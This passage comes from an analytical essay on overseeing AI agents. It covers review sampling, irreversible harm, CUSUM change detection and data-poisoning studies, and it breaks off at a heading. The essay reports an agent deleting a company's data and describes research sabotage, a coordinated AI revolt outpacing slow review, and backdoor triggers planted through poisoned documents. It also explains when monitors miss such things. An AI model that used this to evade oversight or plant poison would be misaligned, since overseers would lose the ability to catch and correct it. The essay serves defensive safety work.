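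Counting each chance to review as one action gives a definite number, but that number depends on how the overseer divides up the work. If a company switched from reviewing commands to reviewing tasks, 20 harmful commands in one task would count as one action instead of 20, even though the agent had done the same thing.

*Some Sample-Size Considerations in Material Accountancy Verification* (Sanborn, 1981) discusses a way for nuclear inspectors to set sample sizes so that the chance of detection depends only on the total amount falsified, not on how it is distributed. Inspectors using this method don't need to count the individual falsifications.

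An overseer of AI could get the same property by basing each action's chance of review on how much the action could cost. Suppose the overseer wants a 95% chance of reviewing at least one harmful action before losses reach $100,000. An action that could cost x dollars then needs a review probability of 1 − 0.05^(x/100,000). This is 95% for an action that could cost $100,000, 26% for one that could cost $10,000 and 0.3% for one that could cost $100. The chance of reviewing at least one harmful action is the same 95% for one harmful action of the first kind, ten of the second or a thousand of the third. The method also requires few reviews when stakes are low, with only about 300 needed for a million commands that could cost $10 each.

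This would make most disputes about units irrelevant, because splitting or merging actions wouldn't change the result. But it requires the overseer to estimate how much harm each action could do before deciding whether to review it. It also assumes that harms add up, so it fails for the reader's example, in which each piece of code seems harmless.

### When actions are not independent

The formula assumes that each harmful action is selected for review independently, but small departures from independence hardly change the result. For example, if the overseer reviews exactly 20 of every 1,000 actions, selecting one action slightly lowers the chance of selecting each of the others. The Mathematical Association of America gives both the exact formula for such cases and the approximation that assumes independence. If 20 of the 1,000 actions are harmful, the exact chance of reviewing at least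 one of them is 33.5%, compared with 33.2% under independence.

Larger departures can make the formula badly misleading. One occurs when reviewers select actions in groups, as in the table's second row. The overseer reviews an average of 0.4 of the 20 harmful commands under either method. But an overseer who reviews by task sees either all 20 or none, so the chance of seeing any falls from 33% to 2%.

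Mistakes in recognition can also be correlated. If reviewers recognise a quarter of the harmful actions they see, it takes 598 harmful actions for a 95% chance that they recognise at least one, but this assumes that their chance of recognising each one they see is independent of the others. Suppose instead that all the actions share one kind of flaw, and that there is a one in four chance that the reviewers know how to spot it. If they don't, they will miss every instance, so the chance of recognition never rises above 25%, however many harmful actions there are.

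Repeated misses are a realistic worry when AI systems do the reviewing. In a guide to evaluating multi-agent systems, OpenAI notes that a specialist agent may miss the same signal across many runs. Running more copies of one monitor would do little to catch what they all miss. Reviewers with different training and methods should help more, since they are less likely to miss the same things.

Correlation can also help the overseer. If a thousand copies share a flaw, a developer who recognises it in one knows what to look for in the others. Repetition can reveal harm that no single review would. OpenAI recommends looking for recurring behaviour across all the recorded runs, because a failure is often larger than one bad response. Suppose 10% of an honest agent's experiments turn out badly, and reviewers sample 200 experiments from another agent and find that 30 did. None of the 30 would look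 suspicious alone, but an honest agent would produce at least that many less than 2% of the time. The overseer has to know the honest rate to make this comparison, and that rate is difficult to measure if every available agent might be misbehaving in the same way.

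## Whether the harm can be undone

Training on past mistakes works only if the company survives them, and most machine learning theory assumes it will. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, by Benjamin Plaut, Hanlin Zhu and Stuart Russell, describes the forms this assumption takes. The standard model of online learning assumes that actions have no permanent effect on the environment. Other models allow lasting effects, but assume either that no effect is irreversible or that someone resets the learner at the start of each attempt.

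In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) show what goes wrong when a mistake cannot be undone, using a choice they call "Heaven or Hell". One action leads to high reward forever, the other leads to low reward forever, and the learner cannot tell which is which. Normally it would try both, but here it cannot undo its first choice. They also give the example of a self-driving car, which cannot make up for a crash by driving well later.

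They also criticise measuring a learner's performance by comparing each action only with the best one still available, because this hides the problem. By that standard, a learner that enters Hell performs perfectly from then on, because every action there is equally bad.

### Sums and products

Plaut, Zhu and Russell define a catastrophe as any irreparable harm, including serious medical errors as well as disasters for society. In their model, the learner's payoff in each round is its chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened yet. The learner tries to maximise the product of these payoffs, which is its chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether, whereas standard online learning maximises their sum.

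Whether harm can be repaired makes a large difference even when the risks are tiny. Suppose each action independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing irreparable harm. The chance of no such harm after 10,000 actions is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If instead each action causes a repairable loss of one ten-thousandth of the value it produces, the total loss after 10,000 actions is still only one ten-thousandth of the total value produced.

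| Actions | Average repairable loss per action | Chance of no irreparable harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01% | 90% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 37% |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.005% |

If each action carries a small, fixed risk, an agent that works long enough will almost certainly cause irreparable harm, while repairable losses continue at a low, steady rate. To keep the total risk of irreparable harm at 1% over 10,000 actions, a developer would have to reduce the risk of each action to about one in a million.

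A falling average loss is therefore not enough. In Christiano's bound, the average loss over T actions shrinks as 1/√T. If the chance of catastrophe per action shrank at the same rate, it would be 1 in 100 over 10,000 actions and 1 in 1,000 over a million. If the agent could carry on after each catastrophe, the expected number of catastrophes would rise from 100 to 1,000. Plaut, Zhu and Russell therefore set a stricter goal, in which the learner's total regret, not just its average, approaches zero as T grows.

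### Asking for help

The learner cannot find out what is dangerous by trying it, so the model includes a mentor, such as a human doctor who supervises an AI doctor. The learner can ask what the mentor would do in the current situation. The learner's regret is the mentor's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe minus its own, so low regret does not ensure safety if the mentor is reckless. The learner never observes its payoffs, because in reality people see whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was.

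The learner also has to be able to apply advice from one situation to another, or it would need to ask every time. Plaut, Zhu and Russell assume "local generalization", meaning that an action the mentor recommends in one situation is almost as safe in a similar one. The extra risk is at most a constant, L, times the distance between the two situations.

Even with this assumption, if a learner asks for help in an ever smaller share of rounds, there are environments in which its regret approaches 1, the highest possible value. In these environments, the mentor is certain to avoid catastrophe and the learner is nearly certain to cause it.

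The proof uses an environment with many kinds of situation, where advice about one kind is useless for the others. Suppose a million rounds are split evenly among 10,000 kinds. In each kind, one of two actions is safe and the other carries an average 1 in 40,000 risk of catastrophe. A learner that asks for advice 1,000 times gets it on at most 1,000 kinds, so it has to guess in the other 9,000, which make up 900,000 rounds. If half its guesses are wrong, it takes the risky action 450,000 times, and its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000.

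The outlook improves if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class of policies that is simple enough for standard online learning. Plaut, Zhu and Russell give an algorithm for this case whose regret and rate of asking both approach zero as T grows. A class is simple enough if it has a finite Littlestone dimension, which is the largest number of mistakes that an adversary can force on the best possible learner. A class with a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of situations for which the class contains every possible combination of answers, also qualifies if the situations come from distributions that are not too concentrated.

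The algorithm keeps a weighted list of candidate policies and picks among them at random, choosing those with more weight more often. It occasionally asks the mentor what to do and lowers the weight of every policy that would have acted differently. It also asks when it is about to take an action that the mentor has not recommended in any sufficiently similar recorded situation. Reweighting the policies limits how often the algorithm makes mistakes, and asking in unfamiliar situations limits how dangerous each mistake is.

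### What the follow-up adds

A learner that only avoids catastrophe may not be useful. In the 2025 paper, Plaut and colleagues also require it to earn rewards, in an environment that is never reset, where some moves are permanent and there are infinitely many possible situations. They start the mentor and the learner from the same place and define regret as the difference between what each earns on its own path. If the mentor reaches a permanently good state and the learner a permanently bad one, every later step adds to the learner's regret. Under assumptions similar to the earlier ones, they prove that the average regret per step and the rate at which the learner asks for help both approach zero.

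They say the algorithm is not ready for practical use. The share of steps on which it asks for help shrinks roughly as T^(−1/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Ignoring constants, after a million steps it would still ask 3% of the time if n is 1, and 53% of the time if n is 10. Describing a company's servers would surely take far more than ten dimensions.

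The algorithm also has to measure perfectly how similar two situations are, which nobody knows how to do. This seems to be the more serious limitation for AI agents, because a dangerous situation can look familiar. The agent at PocketOS was apparently doing a routine task when it deleted the company's data, so a rule that made it ask only in unfamiliar situations might not have helped.

Plaut and colleagues also study an additive measure, which sums the mentor's payoff minus the learner's over all steps. They interpret this sum as the "total amount of irreversible damage", rather than the probability of a single catastrophe, and prove that it too approaches zero. If the mentor does no damage and the learner permanently destroys 0.01% of a company's records with each of 5,000 actions, the total is 0.5, or half the records.

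The average loss in this example is the same 0.01% as in the table, but the company never gets the records back. The total therefore matters when harm cannot be undone, whether one action causes all of it or thousands each cause a little.

### Weighing what is lost

Almost every action has some trivial effect that cannot be undone, such as using electricity or causing someone to read a message. A criterion based on reversibility has to ignore such effects, or it would cover nearly everything an agent does.

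Counting irreversible actions does not measure how much harm an agent does. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that 0.8% of 998,481 sampled tool calls, in which an agent runs a program or uses a service, appeared irreversible. Anthropic's model Claude classified the calls, and the paper's example of an irreversible one is an email to a customer. Most emails to customers are harmless, so the 0.8% must include many calls that hardly matter. A reversible call can also do a lot of damage before anyone reverses it.

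In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) made an early attempt to measure the size of irreversible effects. They wanted an agent to walk around a vase when crossing a room, but to break eggs when making an omelette. Forbidding all irreversible actions would rule out the omelette, so they subtracted a penalty for irreversible effects from the agent's reward. The reward for making an omelette can outweigh this penalty, but the benefit of saving a few seconds by walking through the vase cannot.

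The simplest penalty depends on whether the agent can still get back to a reference state. This penalty is already at its maximum after one broken vase, so a hundred cost no more. Krakovna and colleagues proposed averaging over all N possible states:

d = (1/N) Σₛ max(R(b; s) − R(c; s), 0)

Here R(x; s) measures how easily the agent can reach state s from state x, from 0 to 1, c is the current state, and b is the reference state. The formula gives the average loss of reachability, without subtracting any gains.

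An agent in a room with three intact vases can reach all eight combinations of intact and broken vases, if we ignore how long it needs to get from one state to another. Once it breaks one vase, it can reach only four, so the penalty is 0.5. The penalty is 0.75 for two broken vases and 0.875 for three, while the simple penalty is 1 in every case.

This measure depends on the amount of damage, but not in proportion to what people lose. The penalty for breaking the first vase is larger than the penalty for breaking the other two together, and the penalty is the same for a priceless vase as for a cheap one, because the measure weights every state equally. Krakovna and colleagues recognised that people value some states far more than others, and suggested learning weights from human feedback.

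The experiments used small simulated grid worlds. In one, an agent could reach its goal by pushing a box into a corner, where it would be stuck permanently, or by taking a slightly longer path and pushing the box aside. Pushing it aside was also irreversible, but only in a trivial sense, because the agent could push the box back but would end up on the other side of it. A simple penalty for irreversibility was therefore the same for both paths, and the agent took the shorter one. With relative reachability, it took the longer, safer path.

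Another of their worlds had a conveyor belt carrying sushi to a hungry customer. When the reference was the starting state, the relative penalty led the agent to take the sushi off the belt, because the customer would otherwise eat it, which is irreversible. The agent did not do this when the reference was what would have happened if it had skipped its last action. They conceded that the exact measure is impractical in more complex worlds.

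Later researchers kept the idea of a graded measure. Attainable utility measures the rewards an agent could still earn under various goals, rather than the states it could still reach. The review *Low impact agency* (2023) puts both measures in one family, based on differences in value. In *Learning the Arrow of Time* (2019), the agent learns a quantity that rises when a change is hard to reverse. *POLAR* (2026) applies graded scores to language-model agents, using a structured description of how actions relate to one another.

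*Revisable by Design* (2026), which also concerns language-model agents, counts an action as irreversible if no later action can compensate for it or if compensating would cost too much. This is a better test for classifying failures than whether the earlier state can be reached again, because a company that has lost its data needs to recover it at a price it can afford, but doesn't need its servers to return to exactly their former state.

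### Degrees of reversibility

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) divides agents' actions into five classes. One is for actions that change nothing, and the other four differ in what it takes to recover from the action.

| Class | What recovery takes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Restorable | Writing back a saved copy, before any outsider has seen the change | An edit to a private file |
| Compensable | A further step that leads to an acceptable equivalent at a limited cost | Creating a database table, if deleting it leaves only a harmless trace |
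| Hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Revoked credentials |
| Irreversible | Nothing is enough | A leaked secret |

If an agent revokes the passwords and access keys of a company's engineers, an administrator can issue new ones. Work stops until then, and the harm depends mostly on how long that takes. If an agent publishes an access key, the company can revoke it to prevent further use, but this does not undo what anyone has already done with the key. If an agent publishes patients' medical records, the company cannot revoke them, and a backup cannot make them private again.

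Data deletion can fall into any of several classes of reversibility, as the PocketOS case shows. According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, the backups were on the same volume as the live data, so one deletion removed both, and PocketOS began rebuilding what it could by hand. Tom's Hardware later reported that the cloud provider, Railway, first indicated that it could not recover the data but then restored it, apparently in full. Railway also extended its 48-hour delay on deletions to more cases.

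Whether anyone can undo an agent's action depends on the system around the agent and on how soon someone acts. People first thought the deletion of PocketOS's data was irreversible, but it turned out to be only hard to reverse, because PocketOS needed Railway's help. Under a delayed-deletion policy, a customer who noticed the same command within two days could simply restore the data.

Undoing an action can also cause new harm if other people have since built on it. In tests on text files, Waghmare and Sufi found that restoring a saved copy erased any work people had done after the agent's edit. Merging the versions kept the later work if it was in a separate paragraph, but if both edits were on the same line, a person had to resolve the conflict. Similarly, in degraded research, redoing one experiment takes little work in the first week and much more once fifty others rely on it.

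These classes still depend heavily on judgement. Sufi reviewed 148 of the draft labels with an AI's help and agreed with only 75. Much of the disagreement came from different assumptions, such as whether outsiders had seen a change. *Task-State Governance* (2026) treats a mistaken notice as compensable because the agent can send a cancellation, while Waghmare and Sufi count any intended message to outsiders as irreversible. A cancellation is enough if the notice gave the wrong meeting time but not if it contained a trade secret, so the value of what is lost matters here too.

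Christiano measures the stakes of each action by assuming that the AI behaves well afterwards and so repairs what it can. The stakes therefore already largely reflect whether the harm can be undone, and reversibility doesn't need to be added as a separate property.

### Small losses that nobody can recover

Irreversible harm can be diffuse. Suppose an agent scans 100,000 old letters for an archive and has each original destroyed after scanning, but one scan in ten is illegible. Few of the letters matter much to historians individually, but 10,000 of them are lost for good. Harm can be reversible or irreversible whether it comes from one action or many.

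| | One action | Thousands of actions |
|---|---|---|
| People can largely undo the harm | PocketOS's data, which Railway restored | Degraded research, if the developer redoes it in time |
| Nobody can undo the harm | Deleting a company's only backups | Destroying the letters |

Faulty research can be redone, but the developer has to do it in time. If the developer releases a dangerous model first, thousands of fixable faults will have contributed to harm that can't be undone.

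The letters differ from the earlier case of a 1 in 10,000 risk of ruin per action. In that case, the risk builds up over thousands of actions, but a single action would cause the ruin, so the failure is concentrated. An overseer would want to find that action and block it. Requiring someone to approve the destruction of each letter would take a great deal of time and save very little per decision.

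Judging actions one at a time can also miss the pattern they form. Anthropic says its study of tool calls looked at each action in isolation and could not reconstruct how actions combine over time. Such a study might record 100,000 irreversible but trivial actions at the archive.

A random sample works much better here, because the faults are common and easy to recognise. If someone checks 50 of the first 1,000 scans, they have a more than 99% chance of finding at least one that is illegible. By then the archive has lost about 100 letters. It would have lost none if it had kept the originals until after the check.

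## The delay before harm is detected

The archive should have kept its letters long enough for someone to check the scans. Discussions of the delay before harm is detected often treat three separate intervals as one.

| Interval | Starts | Ends |
|---|---|---|
| Time to harm (h) | With the harmful action | When the harm is complete |
| Detection delay (d) | With the harmful action | When the overseer recognises it |
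| Correction time (c) | When the overseer recognises it | When people have stopped or repaired the harm |

The time half of Greenblatt and Roger's 2023 definition has to be a comparison, because whether a length of time is "too little" for review depends on the overseer. Relative to a given overseer, a failure is concentrated if the harm is complete before the overseer has detected and corrected it. That is, h < d + c, where h is the time until the harm is complete, d is the time until detection, and c is the time correction then takes. The times in the next table are invented.

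| Failure | h | d | c | Concentrated by time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent deletes a company's only backups | Seconds | Minutes | No correction possible | Yes |
| A thousand copies of an agent each take one harmful action | A minute | Two days | An hour | Yes |
| An agent writes a faulty program in January that will erase records on 31 December | 11 months | A month | A minute | No |
| An agent degrades a year of research | A year | Three months | Two months | No |

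The time needed to correct a failure also matters. If the developer in the last row needed ten months to redo the poor research, noticing it after three would be too late. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) argues more generally that detection is worthwhile only if something acts on it. At PocketOS, much of the harm was the 30-hour outage, so noticing the deletion a minute earlier would have made little difference.

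If people correct the agent by training it, Christiano's retraining delay, k, is roughly d + c counted in actions instead of hours. A two-day delay is 480 actions for an agent that takes ten actions an hour, and 480,000 for a thousand copies of that agent.

### Many copies acting at once

Greenblatt and Roger's main example of a failure too fast for review is many copies of an AI misbehaving at the same time. A random 2% sample would include about 20 of a thousand such actions, but if each review takes two days and the harm takes a minute, the reviewers will recognise all 20 too late. Greenblatt and Roger note that a 2% sample would be enough if reviews were instant.

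A developer could avoid the problem by running one copy at a time and waiting for each review to finish. At ten actions an hour and a 2% review rate, the agent would work for about five hours, then wait 48 hours for a review, leaving it idle more than 90% of the time. To lose less working time, Greenblatt and Roger suggest shutting the copies down temporarily only when a monitor flags actions at a much higher rate than usual. The overseer has to decide how long to watch the rate before concluding that it has really changed.

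### Noticing a change

Statisticians call this problem sequential change detection. An overseer receives a stream of observations, such as a monitor's suspicion score for each action. At some unknown moment the agent starts to behave worse, and the scores then follow a different distribution. The overseer wants to raise an alarm soon after that moment, but rarely before it. *Beyond boundaries* (Bartroff and Tartakovsky, 2024) explains that a rule that reacts quickly gives too many false alarms, while a rule that is too strict about avoiding them is slow to detect a real change.

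An early method, the Shewhart chart, compares only the latest observation with a limit and ignores everything before it. In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page proposed keeping a running total instead, a method now called CUSUM, for "cumulative sum". After each observation x, the total W becomes

W = max(0, previous W + ln(f₁(x)/f₀(x))),

where f₀ and f₁ are the probability densities of x before and after the change. The total rises when an observation fits bad behaviour better than good behaviour, and falls when the reverse is true. The overseer raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold.

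Suppose an honest agent's scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the mean rises to 1 when the agent misbehaves. The formula then adds x − 0.5 for each score x. If the total starts at 0 and the scores are 0.2, 1.6, 0.9 and 1.8, the successive totals are 0, 1.1, 1.5 and 2.8.

CUSUM's total never drops below zero, so an agent cannot build up credit through a long period of good behaviour. This makes CUSUM safer for overseeing AI than Dodge's rule, which reduces checking as a producer's record improves.

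Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution*, fixed the average number of observations between false alarms, γ, and looked for the detection rule with the shortest expected delay in the worst case, whenever the change comes and whatever the overseer has seen before it. He showed that as γ grows, CUSUM comes close to the shortest delay any rule can achieve, which is about ln(γ)/D observations. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021) report in their survey, *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, that other researchers later proved a slight modification of CUSUM is exactly optimal by Lorden's standard.

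Here D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average evidence each observation adds once the change has happened. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) explains that, to keep false alarms as rare as γ requires, the overseer must collect ln(γ) units of evidence before raising an alarm, and each observation supplies D units on average.

If the mean of a normally distributed signal shifts by δ standard deviations, then D = δ²/2, so the overseer needs about 2 ln(γ)/δ² observations. The table is based on an average of one false alarm per 10,000 observations, so ln(γ) is 9.21.

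| Shift in standard deviations (δ) | Evidence per observation (δ²/2) | Observations needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 18 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 74 |
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 1,840 |
| 0.01 | 0.00005 | 184,000 |

Halving the shift quadruples the delay, but making false alarms a hundred times rarer lengthens it by only 50%. A Shewhart chart with the same false-alarm rate would need about 305 observations on average to detect a shift of one standard deviation, and about 6,800 to detect a shift of 0.1 standard deviations.

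The formula is accurate only when γ is very large. For γ = 10,000, a more accurate approximation gives a delay of about 15 observations instead of 18 for the large shift, and about 600 instead of 1,840 for a shift of 0.1. The simple formula therefore overestimates the delay, by a factor of about three for the smaller shift.

Xie and colleagues illustrate this with simulated data that shift by 0.1 at observation 500. The change is not visible in a plot of the observations, but CUSUM with a threshold of 2 detected it 60 observations later. A threshold of 1 would have been faster but caused a false alarm at observation 112. The delay of 60 was rather lucky, because by the finer approximation a threshold of 2 gives an average delay of up to about 250 observations and a false alarm about once every thousand.

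Some changes in AI output are much easier to detect, such as when a language model starts making things up. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* estimates that each token (a word or part of a word) supplies about 3.5 units of evidence of this change, 700 times as much as an observation supplies for a shift of 0.1. If one false alarm per 100 tokens is acceptable, the theoretical minimum delay is about 1.3 tokens. However, this limit comes from a simplified model of the signal, not from the performance of a working detector.

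### From observations to hours

The theory measures the delay in observations, and the time needed to collect them depends on how fast the agent works and how many copies are running. At ten actions an hour, one copy produces 1,840 observations in 184 hours, or nearly eight days. A thousand copies working at the same rate produce them in about 11 minutes.

This assumes that the overseer scores every action. If people score a random 2%, one copy takes more than a year to produce enough actions for 1,840 scores, and a thousand copies take about nine hours. Review time adds to this delay, and with a thousand copies it soon becomes the main limit on how quickly harm is detected.

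Suppose an automatic monitor scores every action immediately, but people need two days to investigate an alarm before they stop the agent. Each action after the change costs the company $10.

| | One copy | A thousand copies |
|---|---|---|
| Time until the alarm | 184 hours | 11 minutes |
| Actions until the alarm | 1,840 | 1,840 |
| Further actions during the investigation | 480 | 480,000 |
| Total loss | About $23,000 | About $4.8 million |

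Running more copies of an agent triggers the alarm sooner, but only after the same total number of actions, so the harm done before the alarm is the same. While people investigate after the alarm, a thousand copies do a thousand times as much harm as one.

Pausing the copies during the investigation would limit the loss to about $18,000 in both cases. But with a false alarm every 10,000 actions on average, a thousand copies would trigger one about every hour, and pausing for two days each time would stop nearly all work. The overseer could raise γ to 10 million, which would reduce false alarms to about one every six weeks of work. Since the delay grows only with the logarithm of γ, the alarm for a real change would then come after 19 minutes instead of 11. A large developer can therefore make false alarms very rare with little added delay, provided the monitor's scores contain a usable signal.

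### When the signal is unreliable or absent

These figures apply when the observations are independent, the overseer knows the distributions before and after the change, and the change is sudden and lasting. None of these conditions fits AI agents well.

If all copies get harder tasks on the same day, their scores will rise together even though every copy is honest. Even if this makes the correlation between any two copies' scores at a given moment just 0.01, a thousand copies provide only as much evidence as 91 independent ones, and detection takes about two hours instead of 11 minutes.

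*Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) suggests looking for a change in how each interaction depends on earlier ones, instead of treating interactions as independent. It notes that a fixed baseline may be inadequate when agents learn, drift or face inputs that adapt to them. An overseer could update the baseline regularly, but might then accept a slow decline as normal.

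Uncertainty about the distributions also lengthens the delay. *Minimax Robust Quickest Change Detection* (2009) analyses a version of CUSUM designed for the least favourable distributions the overseer considers possible. It generally performs worse than a version designed for the correct ones. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* avoids part of this problem by fitting its monitors only to runs in which the agent worked properly, so they need no examples of failure. But if an agent has degraded its research from the first day, it has no good runs to fit them to and there is no change to detect.

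In the worst case, the observations follow exactly the same distribution before and after the change, so the divergence D is zero and the expected delay is unlimited. This can happen even when the harm is large, because D measures how much the overseer's observations change, not how much damage the agent does. If reviewers give slightly degraded experiments the same scores as sound ones, the scores will not reveal the difference, however many copies there are.

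Taken literally, the comparison h < d + c would then classify even a decade of slow sabotage as a concentrated failure, because the sabotage is never detected. The number of actions has the same problem as a criterion, and the solution is again to treat failures of recognition separately. The delay was the problem only if more or faster reviewing would have caught the harm in time.

A weak signal falls between these cases because it delays detection, but the overseer can shorten the delay. For a shift of 0.01, one copy would take about two years to supply the 184,000 observations needed, while a thousand copies would take less than a day.

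### Catastrophic actions that leave time

In a 2025 Redwood Research essay, Greenblatt advised blocking some suspicious actions until someone has reviewed them, both when harm needs few actions and when it takes little time. A commenter on Redwood Research's site objected with two examples of harm that needs very few actions but takes a long time to happen: insecure code that rarely runs, and a batch of training data that would spoil the next model. Blocking is necessary only when the harm would happen quickly.

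However, slow harm can be corrected only if someone looks for it. Suppose the insecure code has a 0.5% chance of running on any given day, and the first run would be a catastrophe. Reviewers would always recognise the flaw if they examined the code, which would take them two days.

| What the overseer does | Chance of catastrophe within a year |
|---|---|
| Reviews nothing | 84% |
| Reviews a random 2% of the agent's code | 82% |
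| Reviews all code for this program, without blocking it | 1% |
| Blocks the code until someone has reviewed it | 0% |

Someone has 200 days on average to find the flaw in the code, but this time helps very little if programs are reviewed at random. Most of the benefit comes from identifying the program as one that needs review. Blocking it until the review is finished removes only the last 1% of the risk, though this might well justify a two-day wait if the harm would be catastrophic.

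The objection therefore holds for blocking but not for searching, which matters as much for the insecure code as for the deleted backups.

| | Harm is complete before a review could end it | There is time to review and correct |
|---|---|---|
| Few harmful actions | Find the action and block it (deleted backups) | Find the action, usually without blocking it (insecure code) |
| Many harmful actions | Pause all copies when the monitor raises an alarm (a thousand copies in a minute) | Review a sample later (degraded research) |

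Pausing the copies works only if the monitor raises an alarm and stops them before the minute is over. Otherwise the overseer would have to block actions in this case too.

### Whose delay it is

The time to harm depends mostly on the failure and the system around the agent. A deletion can take effect in seconds on one company's servers but after 48 hours on those of another company whose cloud provider delays deletions. The detection delay and the correction time depend mostly on the overseer, who can shorten them by hiring more reviewers, buying a faster monitor or practising how to restore data.

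The strength of the signal also depends on how the overseer measures it. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* cites work in which probes of a model's internal state predicted eventual failure from the first round, much earlier than was possible from its observable behaviour. An agent that seems to change by 0.1 standard deviations when people read its output might therefore change much more on another measure. In the normal model, tripling the shift would cut the delay to one ninth.

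One developer may also have several overseers with different delays. Greenblatt and Roger imagine a coordinated revolt in which human reviewers quickly find some actions suspicious but aren't certain enough to shut everything down. They refer the case to a slower investigation, and the AIs succeed before it ends. The failure is concentrated relative to the slow investigation, which runs out of time. It is a failure of recognition relative to the quick review, because the reviewers examine the actions in time but can't tell whether they are dangerous.

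The delay before harm is detected depends on the overseer as well as the failure, so calling a failure concentrated by time is incomplete without naming the overseer. If a thousand copies of an AI system do grave harm in a minute, reviewers who take two days will be too late, but a monitor that can recognise the harm and stop every copy within ten seconds can act in time.

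## Data poisoning experiments

The commenter on Redwood Research's site gave, as one example, a batch of training data that would misalign the next generation of models. The Redwood Research essay under discussion lists training the next generation of AI systems among the work an AI could sabotage.

Data poisoning experiments provide the nearest evidence. They measure how many harmful examples it takes to change a model, so they allow a more concrete test of the four criteria than invented cases do.

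### Four stages of a poisoning failure

A poisoning failure has four stages, and people could reasonably say that the failure occurs at any of them. The dates in the table are invented.

| Stage | Date | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Planting: an AI writes harmful examples | January | Delete the examples |
| Training: the developer trains a new model on them | March | Train the behaviour away, or start again without the examples |
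| Deployment: the developer releases the model | June | Withdraw the model |
| Harm: the model behaves harmfully | August | Repair the damage, if anyone can |

The time to harm is seven months if the harmful action is planting the data, two months if it is releasing the model, and perhaps only seconds if it is the model's own output in August. A four-week review would finish in time in the first two cases but far too late in the last.

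A deployed model may also read a web page or clinical note that contains hostile instructions and follow them immediately. For tools that retrieve documents or act as agents, *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* describes this risk as often more pressing than data poisoning. The overseer also has much less time to intervene, because the planted text can cause harm without anyone training a model on it first.

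### How many documents it takes

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of a model's training data, which would make large models very hard to poison. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Each model's data contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, meant to teach it to produce gibberish whenever a prompt contained a trigger phrase.

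The poisoning failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size tested. Souly and colleagues measured the effect by perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable. An increase of 50 already means noticeably garbled text, and by the end of training the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200.

The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens. They make up 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, which trained on about twenty times as much clean text. Their effect changed little despite the smaller share.

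Two further sets of experiments gave similar results. In one, Souly and colleagues continued training an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, even though their share of the data ranged from 0.1% to 5%. In the other, they taught GPT-3.5 Turbo the same behaviour by fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, specialised dataset. The success rate passed 80% with 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000.

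The harm a poisoned document can do depends partly on training settings that the developer may choose months after someone wrote the document. When Souly and colleagues lowered the learning rate, which controls how much each example changes the model, the number of poisoned documents needed for 80% attack success rose from 20 to 90.

Producing gibberish is also a simple behaviour. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviour, such as an agent taking harmful actions in particular circumstances, would need more data. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that the largest model Souly's team tested was much smaller than today's leading models. The team's result makes poisoning those leading models more plausible, but it doesn't show that 250 documents could teach one of them to steal data.

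### Harm without a trigger

Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, studied a failure that needs no trigger. They replaced some of the text in The Pile, a popular training dataset, with medical misinformation. Replacing 0.001% of the tokens was enough to make the resulting models more likely to repeat medical errors. In a passage quoted in Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, they describe this as one million of 100 billion tokens, or 2,000 articles, and report a 4.8% increase in harmful content.

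The experiment used small models, which had 1.3 billion or 4 billion parameters and were trained on 31.4 billion or 104.7 billion tokens, according to Alber and colleagues' supplement. The researchers reviewed by hand hundreds of passages that the models generated from ordinary openings such as "side effects of". The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on standard medical benchmarks, so a developer who relied on those scores would not have noticed the poisoning.

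Alber and colleagues' result differs from the gibberish result in how the harm occurs. A model that repeats medical errors slightly more often does harm through many answers to many patients, though each answer may matter little. Planting the data could therefore be a single concentrated act that leads to a diffuse failure by the model trained on it.

General damage to a model also seems to depend on the share of poisoned data instead of the count. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained models on poisoned and clean data and compared how well they predicted clean text. For a poisoned share ε, the relative increase in perplexity was roughly

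Δ = Cεᵃ,

where C and the exponent a changed with model size and training time. There was no trigger, and the shares were larger than in studies of targeted attacks.

Halder and colleagues prove that if the training objective changes smoothly with the share of poisoned data, the damage should normally grow with the square of that share, so the exponent a should be 2. The exponents they found in their models were not whole numbers. They suggest that this is due to rare, extreme examples, which carry useful information but also give poisoned data more influence.

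If C and a stayed the same, spreading a fixed number of poisoned documents through twenty times as much data would cut the damage 400-fold if the exponent were 2, and about 4.5-fold if it were 0.5. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, the same dilution made little difference. A model can apparently learn a rare response to a particular phrase from a few hundred examples without much interference from the rest of its data, while its general quality depends on all its training data. So the 250-document result is a poor guide to how much bad data it would take to make a model slightly worse at research.

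### Narrow data with broad effects

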